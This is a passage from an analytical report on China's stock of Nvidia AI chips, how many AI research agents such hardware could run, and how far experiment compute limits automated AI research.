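if all the Hoppers are H100s, and about 750,000 if they are all H200s. Epoch AI's arithmetic figure is 660,000. By arithmetic speed, then, China has more smuggled Nvidia computing power than legal. By bandwidth, it has about three times as much legal as smuggled.

Another possible unit is the GB300-equivalent for agent work. At the rough per-chip values in the benchmarks section, the 1.93 million legal chips equal only about 18,000 to 87,000 GB300s, compared with the 1.5 million GB300s that existed worldwide at the end of 2025. The stock is therefore small next to the newest chips, even though it looks large next to H100s when counted by memory.

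### China's share of the world's chips

Shares of the world stock also change with the unit, and they are comparable only if they refer to the same date. The world stock grows so fast that a share can halve in a year even if no chips are lost.

At the end of 2025, the world had about 20 million H100e by Epoch AI's count. For memory bandwidth, Epoch AI estimates that designers had shipped chips with a combined 68 to 75 million TB/s. That total appears to be for the same date, since 20 million H100s would have 67 million TB/s and world bandwidth was growing more than fourfold a year. The four legal Nvidia chips in China have

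(198,000 + 121,000) × 2.0 + 116,000 × 3.35 + 1,495,000 × 4.0 ≈ 7.0 million TB/s.

| Chips in China, end of 2025 | Share of world arithmetic speed | Share of world memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| A100, A800, H800 and H20 | 2.2 percent | 9 to 10 percent |
| The same plus smuggled chips (median) | 5.5 percent | 12 to 14 percent |

Neither row includes Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* includes Huawei's chips and puts Chinese companies' share of the world's arithmetic speed at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. The explorer leaves out smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, it also counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that owns them, so the capacity that ByteDance rents in Malaysia doesn't count as Chinese. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share in the same database at about 11 percent when measured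 in gigawatts of power. Older and slower chips use more power per operation, so a country with many of them has a larger share when measured by power.

A newer Epoch AI database uses customs records and data on domestic production to track chips to the country where they end up. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The 10 percent is not directly comparable with the 5 percent for ownership because it includes all Chinese-made chips, covers a later period and counts chips by location rather than owner.

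We can roughly convert these newer shares to bandwidth. Epoch AI published them in October 2026, so the records probably run to about the middle of that year. World arithmetic capacity had been growing 2.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the stock would be about 1.6 times as large in mid-2026 as at the end of 2025. If bandwidth grew equally fast, the four older chips would have fallen to about 1.4 percent of the world's arithmetic speed and 6 percent of its bandwidth. If all other chips have the same ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic speed in every country, China's share is about 14 percent by bandwidth, compared with 10 percent by arithmetic speed, and the American share is about 69 percent, compared with 72 percent.

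China's position therefore improves when the total is measured in bandwidth, but the United States still has about five times as much. The H20's contribution shrinks every month because deliveries ended in April 2025.

### Older chips outside China

A800s, H800s and H20s are almost all in China, so the older stock elsewhere is mainly A100s. The size of that stock is uncertain, but if the 198,000 A100s in China are 10 to 20 percent of all those sold, other countries bought between 0.8 and 1.8 million. Nvidia's revenue suggests a similar number. Its computing revenue was $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023, when the A100 was its main product, which is equivalent to about 930,000 A100s at $12,200 each. Sales in 2020, 2021 and later in 2023 would add to this.

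Most of these A100s belong to countries and companies that can also buy Blackwells. A million A100s can do roughly as much agent work as 13,000 to 24,000 GB300s, which is less than 2 percent of the GB300s that existed at the end of 2025. A100s matter more to a university or small company that has nothing newer.

### What shrinks the stock

Cumulative sales figures include chips that have since failed or been replaced. Epoch AI puts a typical chip's lifespan at three to six years but doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract burned-out chips either.

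If owners retire chips evenly between their third and sixth years, about two-thirds of China's A100s would be gone by December 2026, along with a fifth of the A800s and H800s. No H20s would have been retired, because even the oldest would be less than three years old. The legal Nvidia stock would lose about 16 percent of its total arithmetic speed but only 6 percent of its total bandwidth.

Retirement is mostly an economic decision, so this is probably too pessimistic for China. The American cloud company CoreWeave had 17,000 chips at the end of 2022, and Epoch AI assumes it retired about half of them within a year to make room for H100s. For 2026, Epoch AI assumes CoreWeave retires none, because demand for older chips is strong. A Chinese company that cannot easily buy a replacement has even more reason to keep an A100 running. Smuggled chips may wear out sooner, since Nvidia won't service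 them.

Older chips use more electricity than new ones for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 or H200 needs 1,472 watts, including its share of the server and network but not cooling. At that rate, all 1.93 million legal chips would draw 2.8 gigawatts. The real figure is lower, because A100s use much less power than H100s and H20s probably do too. By the high estimate, these chips can do as much agent work as 87,000 GB300s, which would draw about 0.2 gigawatts at 2,258 watts each. Even if the older chips draw half as much as an H100 on average, they use at least seven times as much electricity as GB300s for the same agent work.

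Chips also sit in warehouses and unfinished data centers before they are used. Nvidia often records revenue when it delivers chips to a server assembler, and the finished server may not start running for weeks or months after that. The delay at CoreWeave was about three months in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's model. It no longer matters much for H20s, because the last of them arrived more than a year and a half ago.

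The Trump administration began allowing Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in late 2025. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress in July 2026 that very few had reached China or Hong Kong. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US license is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

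About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Beijing had not approved large imports because it wants to rely less on American technology. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small numbers had come in through intermediaries, so the mainland probably had tens of thousands of H200s.

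The waiting chips equal 600,000 H100s by arithmetic speed, more than the entire legal Nvidia stock on the mainland. By bandwidth they equal 860,000 H100s, or about 40 percent of that stock measured the same way. Running them in Hong Kong is not practical because they would need nearly 0.9 gigawatts before cooling, and Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that the city can't power them. AsiaOne reports that total approvals may come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Chinese officials also want companies to use H200s for training and domestic chips for inference, so many of the 600,000 might never run an agent even if all of them crossed the border.

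Orders for weaker chips are larger still. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million export-compliant RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. There are twice as many cards on order as H20s ever delivered, but the H200's history is a good reason to leave them out of the total until they arrive.

Prices suggest that few good chips on the mainland are idle. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan there, about three times as much as a year earlier. Buyers may be paying partly for the H200's strength in training, which an H20 can't match. But if four-fifths of China's chips were idle at any given time, as Corvino's calculation assumes, their owners could earn a lot by renting them out, and it would be hard to explain why prices tripled.

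## Estimates of how many research agents a stock can run

We need a conversion rate between computing and work to estimate how many research agents a stock of chips can run. Published estimates use three very different rates, and their results for the same chips can differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Three ways to convert chips into workers

The brain-based method divides a stock's arithmetic speed by an estimate of the human brain's, often 10^15 operations per second. It assumes that an AI model needs as much arithmetic as a brain to do the same work. It doesn't account for memory, so an H20 always counts as 0.15 of an H800.

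The token-based method estimates how many tokens the chips can produce and divides by the number a worker or a task needs. *Counting AGIs*, a review of such estimates, quotes a simple version in which GPT-4's developer could run about 300,000 copies at once, each writing 10 words per second. The method's weakness is that nobody knows how many of a model's tokens equal an hour of a person's thought.

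The benchmark-based method multiplies the number of chips by the number of agents each can serve at a set speed. It accounts for memory, links and software, but it assumes real agents behave like the recorded ones. The definition of one agent also varies between benchmarks. In AA-AgentPerf, each simulated agent works through one recorded session. SemiAnalysis explains that AgentX counts session trees, so a main conversation and all its subagents count as one.

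### Epoch AI's digital workers at OpenAI

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), Epoch AI compared the token-based and brain-based methods on the same chips. It estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e and used 44 percent of them, or 480,000, for inference. If those chips sustain 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed, they do about 10^25 operations per day. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens per day. An estimate based on ChatGPT's traffic was about 20 trillion, and combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

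Epoch AI then converted OpenAI's token output into a number of human workers in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words per minute or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which makes OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. The second uses software tasks that the evaluation group METR had timed people on. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Together, the two methods gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

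With the brain-based method, the same chips equal only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI calls this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, although that estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger. A factor of 500 does fit a comparison of the computing power needed to match a person's thinking speed. A person's 240,000 tokens per day are about 8.3 per second over an eight-hour day, for which GPT-5 would need 0.8 to 5 trillion operations per second. That is 200 to 1,200 times less than the 10^15 operations per second assumed for the brain.

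Epoch AI stresses that these workers exist only for tasks that AI can already do. The number still matters for research because the leading AI companies together employ only around 10,000 people, not all of them researchers.

In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed used prices to reach a similar exchange rate, finding that about $80 of tokens replaced 13 hours of human work on METR's tasks. That is roughly $6 per hour, half the hourly cost of an H100 at the time, so half an H100 does the work of one expert. This estimate treats the price of tokens as the cost of running the chips, and it too covers only tasks the models could solve.

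### Epoch AI's agent population through 2027

Epoch AI's newer estimate uses the benchmark-based method. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the processor, because its supply limits how many AI chips companies can make. They convert projected shipments for 2025 through 2027 into GB300-equivalents and multiply by the number of agents that one GB300 can run. Each agent is one continuously running session.

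The number of agents a stock of chips can run depends mainly on the model. In the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) gives a range of 30 to 170 million agents for frontier models, with 30 to 60 million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent running continuously works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a full-time employee, so 1.9 billion agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

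If Li and Bye used NVIDIA's figure of 57.5 V4 Pro agents per GB300, their 1.9 billion agents imply about 33 million GB300-equivalents. Each chip could then run only one or two Claude Fable 5 agents, so it would run 32 to 63 times as many agents with V4 Pro.

Li and Bye also estimate that if a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Divided among a fifth of the 30 to 60 million Claude agents, that is about $440,000 per agent per year, or $50 for each hour an agent runs.

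### How much inference one researcher uses

OpenAI's data on its own staff, published in *Research acceleration* (2026), offer a check on these figures. The median member of its research organization used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median was more than $600 of inference per day at the prices outside customers pay, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. For every eight-hour workday of human labor, the organization's agents ran for 3.1 workdays, or about 25 hours.

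We can estimate a minimum cost per agent-hour from this. If a tenth of the staff use at least $7,000 a day and the next 40 percent at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day. Dividing by 25 hours gives $38 per agent-hour, fairly close to the $50 implied by Li and Bye's revenue estimate.

Epoch AI calculates that $300 a day, the most that some Apple engineers may spend, buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 if each comes with 25 input tokens, most of them cached. At that rate, $38 buys about 630,000 output tokens. Agents in METR's RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, wrote far less, at about 62,000 output tokens per hour, or 499,000 per eight-hour run, according to caseymilkweed. The difference may be partly because newer agents run several subagents at once. Agents that read longer texts would also spend more of the $38 on input and write less.

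Use is still rising fast. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases that rate on the same price-based measure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users among the researchers were using up to $23,000 worth a day.

### One million H20s running DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a good model for a worked example because Ant Group measured both its reading and its writing speed on H20s. The number of agents that can run at once is

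agents = chips × share for research × output tokens per second per chip × 3,600 ÷ output tokens per agent-hour.

In Ant Group's tests with 128,000 tokens of context, one H20 wrote about 520 tokens per second or read about 1,000. If the system must read r new tokens for each token it writes, the average output of all the chips, including those that only read, is

throughput = 1 ÷ (1/520 + r/1,000) tokens per second per chip.

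At AgentX's ratio of 320 input tokens per output token, reusing 90 percent of the input gives an r of 32 and a throughput of 29. With 95 percent reuse, r is 16 and throughput is 56, and with 99 percent, r is 3.2 and throughput is 195. RE-Bench agents had only 58 input tokens per output token, so they would reach a throughput of 195 with about 95 percent reuse.

In the low case, 5 percent of the chips run research agents. This is close to the compute forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a leading company runs its automated researchers on 6 percent of its computing power. The middle case is 20 percent. DeepSeek's servers in early 2025 suggest a similar number, since on average about 18 percent of the servers it needed at the peak were free. The high case is 50 percent, which would suit a company with few customers.

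The middle case assumes that each agent writes 60,000 output tokens per hour, close to the RE-Bench figure. At the 32 tokens per second that each request received in Ant Group's test, an agent would write for about half of every hour. The low case assumes 200,000 tokens per hour, which requires subagents working in parallel. The high case assumes only 20,000 because the agent spends most of its time waiting for experiments.

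| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input reused | 90 percent | 95 percent | 99 percent |
| Output tokens per second per H20 | 29 | 56 | 195 |
| Share of chips for research | 5 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent |
| Output tokens per agent-hour | 200,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Agents on one million H20s | 26,000 | 670,000 | 18 million |

The middle case works out as

1,000,000 × 0.20 × 56 × 3,600 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 670,000 agents,

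or about 3.4 for each chip assigned to research. The low and high cases are unlikely because every assumption has to err in the same direction. The high case also requires 35 agents per research chip, so most of the waiting agents' caches would have to be in the servers' ordinary memory or on drives. Ordinary memory usually holds a copy of everything in the chips' own cache. For that reason, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* finds that it helps most when it offers roughly 1.5 to 3 times as much space as that cache.

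Even the middle case depends on well-tuned software. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T* lists 344 tokens per second per H200 when each user gets 19 tokens per second. That figure probably counts input tokens as well as output. If the test used the common setting of eight input tokens per output token, the H200 generated only about 38 output tokens per second, while the formula gives about 100 for an H20 under the same conditions. An operator without Ant Group's tuning might therefore run less than half as many agents.

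### The same calculation for H800s and A100s

Nobody has published V4 Pro speeds for H800s, so this estimate uses test results from the older DeepSeek-R1. The H100 matches the H800 in arithmetic speed and memory, and in the R1 tests described earlier it read about 3.2 times as fast as an H20 and wrote about 3.9 times as fast. Applying these ratios to V4 Pro gives an H800 about 3,200 tokens per second for reading and 2,000 for writing. The H800's NVLink is slower than the H100's, which could reduce both speeds.

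The A100 estimate is even less reliable. The A100 lacks 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so its arithmetic speed for this model is about a sixth of the H800's, and it would process around 500 input tokens per second. It would generate about 1,200 output tokens per second, based on its memory bandwidth. Both figures depend on someone writing the missing software and spreading the model over enough servers to leave room for caches.

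| One million chips | Output tokens per second per chip | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 29, 56 or 195 | 26,000 | 670,000 | 18 million |
| H800 | 95, 182 or 667 | 86,000 | 2.2 million | 60 million |
| A100 | 15, 30 or 138 | 14,000 | 360,000 | 12 million |

In the middle case, an H20 is worth about 0.3 of an H800 and nearly twice as much as an A100. For this model, the H20 and the A100 have nearly the same peak arithmetic speed, 296 trillion operations per second for the H20 in 8-bit formats and 312 trillion for the A100 in 16-bit ones. The H20's estimate is higher because it reached a larger share of its peak speed in the R1 tests than the H100 did, and the A100 is assumed to reach the same share as the H100.

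Given the chip counts in the previous section, China's legal Nvidia stock could run about 1.4 million agents in the middle case, around 1 million of them on H20s. The estimate is about 55,000 agents in the low case and about 37 million in the high case.

### Which assumption moves the answer most

Changing one assumption at a time and leaving the others at their middle values gives these ranges:

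| Assumption | Range | Agents on one million chips | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share for research | 5 to 50 percent | 170,000 to 1.7 million | 10 times |
| Output tokens per agent-hour | 200,000 to 20,000 | 200,000 to 2.0 million | 10 times |
| Input reused | 90 to 99 percent | 350,000 to 2.3 million | 7 times |
| Type of chip | A100 to H800 | 360,000 to 2.2 million | 6 times |

The owner chooses the share for research and can change it in a day. Token use, however, is uncertain, and its range may be too narrow. At the 630,000 tokens per hour estimated from OpenAI's spending, the middle case would fall to about 64,000 agents.

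The choice of model matters more than anything in the table. If the ratio between V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 in Li and Bye's estimates also held for H20s, a million H20s could run only 11,000 to 21,000 agents of Claude Fable 5's size. But the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47 percent per quarter over the past three years, according to research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson that Stewart summarizes. Much of that decline comes from better models and software, so a fixed stock of old chips can run more agents of the same quality each year.

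The conversion method affects the estimate about as much as the model does. The next table applies all three methods to 200,000 chips, the number used for research in the middle case. The brain-based row assumes that chips sustain 12 percent of their peak speed, as Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply. The benchmark-based row multiplies NVIDIA's figure of 57.5 agents per GB300 by the rough number of GB300-equivalents from the benchmarks section.

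| Method | 200,000 H20s | 200,000 H800s | 200,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-based | 7,000 | 47,000 | 7,500 |
| Benchmark-based | 70,000 to 580,000 | 460,000 | 150,000 to 280,000 |
| Token-based, middle case | 670,000 | 2.2 million | 360,000 |

The token-based results are higher than the benchmark-based ones partly because they rely on Ant Group's tuned code and set no time limit for the first token. An agent in the middle case also averages only 17 tokens per second, including pauses, while Artificial Analysis requires at least 20 during each reply, or 30 according to NVIDIA's description of the same test. For H20s, the brain-based estimate is about a hundredth of the token-based one, and there is little reason to prefer it now that we can measure how many tokens agents use.

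At caseymilkweed's exchange rate, 200,000 H20s are equivalent to about 120,000 human experts working at any moment. This figure counts the experts needed to do the same work, so it is consistent with a much larger number of agents.

### Why copies are not interchangeable

A count of agents doesn't show how fast each one works. The *AI 2027* forecast describes a million copies that each think at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second. An H20 agent that writes 32 tokens per second works at only about four times the speed of human thought. About twenty such agents could write as many words as one of the fast copies, but they could not finish a long chain of reasoning as quickly, because each step depends on the one before. A chain of a million tokens takes 8.7 hours at 32 tokens per second and 1.5 hours at 180, the fastest service level in AA-AgentPerf.

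An operator can make agents faster by running fewer of them, but total output falls sharply. In Ant Group's tests, eight H20s generated 271 tokens per second for a single request, or 32 per second for each of 128 simultaneous requests. Making one agent about eight times as fast therefore uses the token-generating capacity that could serve 128 agents at the lower speed.

A weaker model also needs more attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March. If attempts succeed independently and failures are easy to spot, the average number of attempts per success is one divided by the success rate. That average fell from 4.3 to 2.2, so half as many agents could do the same work. For tasks of four to eight hours,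 success rose from 13 to 35 percent, and the average fell from 7.7 attempts to 2.9.

More copies may not make up for a weaker model, because their attempts are not fully independent. If a model doesn't understand a problem, a hundred copies may all make the same mistake. The success rate varies widely by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing inference and serving code. Owners of old chips need the second kind of work to get more out of their hardware.

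Paying users compete with agents for chips. At StepFun's assumed 2025 rent of $0.80 per chip-hour, setting aside 200,000 H20s for research means giving up about $1.4 billion a year in rent. Night-time capacity costs less because customers need fewer chips then, but agents that use it have to stop or slow down in the morning.

Researchers may run out of useful work for agents before they run out of chips. Suppose a company's researchers spend as much on agents as OpenAI's, where the median is $600 a day. At the rate for Apple's engineers, $600 buys about 10 million output tokens. If each output token requires reading about five new input tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, one H20 running V4 Pro could write about 12 million tokens a day. The median researcher would therefore need less than one H20, a researcher at the 90th percentile about nine, and one spending $23,000 a day about 31. V4 Pro is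 cheaper than OpenAI's model, so its tokens would probably be worth less.

Agents also still need human help. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July. At its August ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, 10,000 researchers would keep only about 10,000 agents running around the clock, fewer than the low case for a million H20s. If agent-hours have since doubled every month, as spending has, the same researchers could now keep over 100,000 running, still well below the middle case.

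## How far research depends on experiments as well as agents

An agent usually has to train a model to test an idea for a better one. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, three times as many as inference. It depends mostly on arithmetic speed, and an H20 does arithmetic at only 15% of the speed of an H800. A company with many H20s could therefore have plenty of chips to run agents but too few to run the agents' experiments.

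### What agents' experiments cost

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign at ByteDance in which four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with an eight-chip server, spent 104 hours turning a raw 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model into an assistant. The result scored about as well as Alibaba's own version. The campaign cost about $11,800, and the agents' inference accounted for 9 percent of that. The agents spent 87 percent of their time waiting for jobs to finish, so their inference cost $2.60 per agent-hour, compared with the $38 estimated earlier for agents at OpenAI.

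The gap between the cost of chip time and the cost of tokens varies widely. Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026), in *ComputeWise*, asked Opus 5.5 to choose among nine optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model's weights in training). One run used about $2 of tokens and about $520 of chip time over 19 hours. *AlphaLab* (2026) reports a narrower gap because its experiments were small, with one research campaign using $120 to $200 of tokens and $100 to $600 of chip time. On shared clusters, experiments may also have to wait for chips. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent's own steps took seconds to a minute and training took minutes to days, but the wait for a free chip was often the longest part.

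The ByteDance agents had eight chips each for experiments, and most of the agents in *ComputeWise* had four. The middle case in the previous section put about 11 agents on one H800. If each agent also uses one to eight H800s for experiments, the experiments need roughly 10 to 90 times as much hardware as running the agent itself. The 1.4 million agents in that case would need at least 1.4 million H800s for experiments, which together would have more than three times the arithmetic speed of China's whole legal Nvidia stock. The real need is smaller because many agents write code or check results without training anything, but it would have to be far smaller before the number of agents, rather than the supply of chips for experiments, limited research.

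Company budgets also suggest that experiments are expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on research computing with the estimated cost of training the models they released:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
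| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Epoch AI concludes elsewhere that companies behind the frontier have not learned enough from the leaders to remove the cost of experiments. MiniMax's higher share might suggest that such a company can copy what works and skip most experiments, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training compute went to a single video model.

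*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI clearly finds agents worth the chips, but the starting share is unknown. If it was 0.1%, 90% of the research compute would still go to other uses.

### What researchers expected from a surge in labor

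Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for a 900-fold increase in research labor. The interviewees guessed that AI progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed their uncertainty.

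If progress rises with some fixed power of labor, those guesses imply that each doubling of labor speeds progress by only 7 to 36 percent. Most of the five said the main obstacle was how long experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

They disagreed about how far extra labor could get around this. Small experiments need little compute and mostly take time to code, so abundant labor would allow many more. But some techniques work only at large scale. Training on human feedback, for example, may help GPT-3 a lot but do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2. Some thought better experimental design would help only a little, because people are already good at it and results are noisy. One thought that a few experiments produce most of the value and that more careful thought would find them more often.

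The sample was small, five people recruited through personal contacts, and they were guessing before anyone had useful research agents. In the scenario, the chips for the copies also came on top of the company's normal compute. A company with a fixed stock would have to take those chips from experiments, so it would gain less.

### Can labor replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this from company data. Let A be the quality of a company's algorithms, K its research compute and L its research labor. In their model

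rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

Here θ is a constant, φ describes how past progress affects new progress, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for losses when many people work in parallel. F is the total research effort:

F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight on compute. The key parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, labor can stand in for compute. Below 1, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research effort, however much labor a company adds.

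If labor increases 900-fold while compute stays fixed, research effort rises about 300-fold when σ is 2.58, 30-fold when σ is 1 and only twofold when σ is 0.5, assuming equal weights and equal starting amounts of K and L. The interviewees' range of 2 to 20 would fit a σ between 0.5 and 1 if progress rises in proportion to effort.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies respond to prices. If w is the wage and r the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will choose

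ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(w ÷ r).

They estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models, gave −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labor can't replace such experiments at all.

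An example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, and companies buy six times as much per researcher. A sixfold response to a twofold price change implies a σ of about 2.58. But suppose the largest models have also grown sixfold. Each full-size experiment then costs three times as much relative to wages, and companies still run as many per researcher as before. They did not replace experiments with labor when experiments became more expensive, so σ is zero.

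We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments, which is the key input in the second version, the same for every company and year. The first version's result depends heavily on how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowers its σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1. Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham and others, now call the findings inconclusive.

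Which version better fits a company with older chips depends partly on the company's aims. If it wants to match the largest American models, its experiments have to grow as those models do, so the pessimistic version fits better. If it only wants to improve models of a fixed size, its experiments will need less compute over time as algorithms improve, and labor may be able to replace more of the compute.

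### Getting more from each experiment

The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that much of the compute used for experiments contributes very little. A researcher who picks better experiments, runs them at a smaller scale and stops them early needs fewer chips for the same result. Agents can make all of these decisions using only inference compute.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate, fixed agent writes the code and runs it on one H100 for up to 40 hours. Human experts did the same tasks with the same agent. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

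Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking can replace chips. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It was 1.38 times as efficient with its chip time, but the total cost rose by 53 percent. The interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The trade is more attractive for a company with spare H20s, because the extra thinking would run on chips that are poor at experiments.

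The multiplier could be smaller in practice for two reasons. First, the tasks fit on one chip and have a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier roughly halved. Second, Opus 5.5 is a closed American model, and the open models that a Chinese company could run on its own chips are less capable.

Pakhomov and colleagues studied a simpler kind of waste, using a simulated GPU that replays recorded training runs at their original speed so that agents can plan experiments without real hardware. The eight models they tested used 52 percent of their chip time for work needed to reach the answer and 22 percent for unnecessary runs, and left the chips idle for the remaining 26 percent. In the optimizer task, it was clear within half an hour that eight of the nine candidates could not win, but Opus 5.5 trained all of them to the end.

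Software removed over 80 percent of this extra time by making the agent first write down which early results would make other runs unnecessary, then stopping those runs automatically. Telling the agents to hurry didn't fix the problem. With four of the five models tested, a run cost under $15 in tokens and freed up to 57 chip-hours, worth about $390 at the price used for the optimizer example. Pakhomov and colleagues selected tasks where waste persisted, so ordinary research may have less to cut. In the ByteDance campaign, chips sat idle waiting for an agent less than 1 percent of the time.

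Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, gave ten agents 1,000 chip-hours each to turn the same base model into an assistant. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 19 chip-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that used about 1,000 each. This shows that a poor plan can waste nearly all of a budget, but not what extra chips would have done for any one agent, because the agents differed in skill as well as in chip use.

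Some experiments also suit the H20 better than ordinary training does, because reinforcement learning and evaluation involve a lot of writing. In the ByteDance campaign, 14 percent of the available chip time went to fine-tuning and similar training, 40 percent to reinforcement learning, 17 percent to generating samples and 22 percent to evaluation. The remaining 7 percent was unused. If writing took up half of the reinforcement learning time and all of the time spent on generating samples and evaluation, it accounted for about 63 percent of the time used.

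Suppose an H20 does the writing at 0.39 of an H800's speed, as in the DeepSeek-R1 comparison earlier, and the rest at 0.15. Its value on the whole mix is then

1 ÷ (0.63 ÷ 0.39 + 0.37 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 0.25.

An H20 would therefore be worth about a quarter of an H800 for this kind of research. It could be worth up to 0.39 of an H800 if it did only the writing, using the systems described earlier that send writing and training to different chips.

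### Why many slow experiments don't equal a few fast ones

Slow but numerous chips are most useful when work can run in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives two reasons why research often can't. First, some steps in experiments must run in order, because each training step needs the result of the previous one and researchers often need one result before choosing the next experiment. Second, agents have to avoid repeating each other's work and combine their findings. Better tools can ease both constraints, but Trammell notes that hardly anyone has measured how fast.

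H20s are a particular problem when experiments must run one after another. Based on arithmetic speed, an experiment that takes a day on eight H800s takes almost a week on eight H20s. The company can finish it in a day on 53 H20s if the experiment can be split across that many chips without losing time to communication. Otherwise, the company can run more experiments in parallel but must wait longer for each round of results.

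*Infrathon* (2026) compares these two ways of using chips. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 worked on six tasks in optimizing AI software, using either one long run or two or four shorter runs with the same total chip-hours. Only the best of the shorter runs counted. The long run won nine of twelve comparisons, including all four on whole systems. Short runs did about as well on individual low-level operations, where an agent probably has less to learn from earlier attempts.

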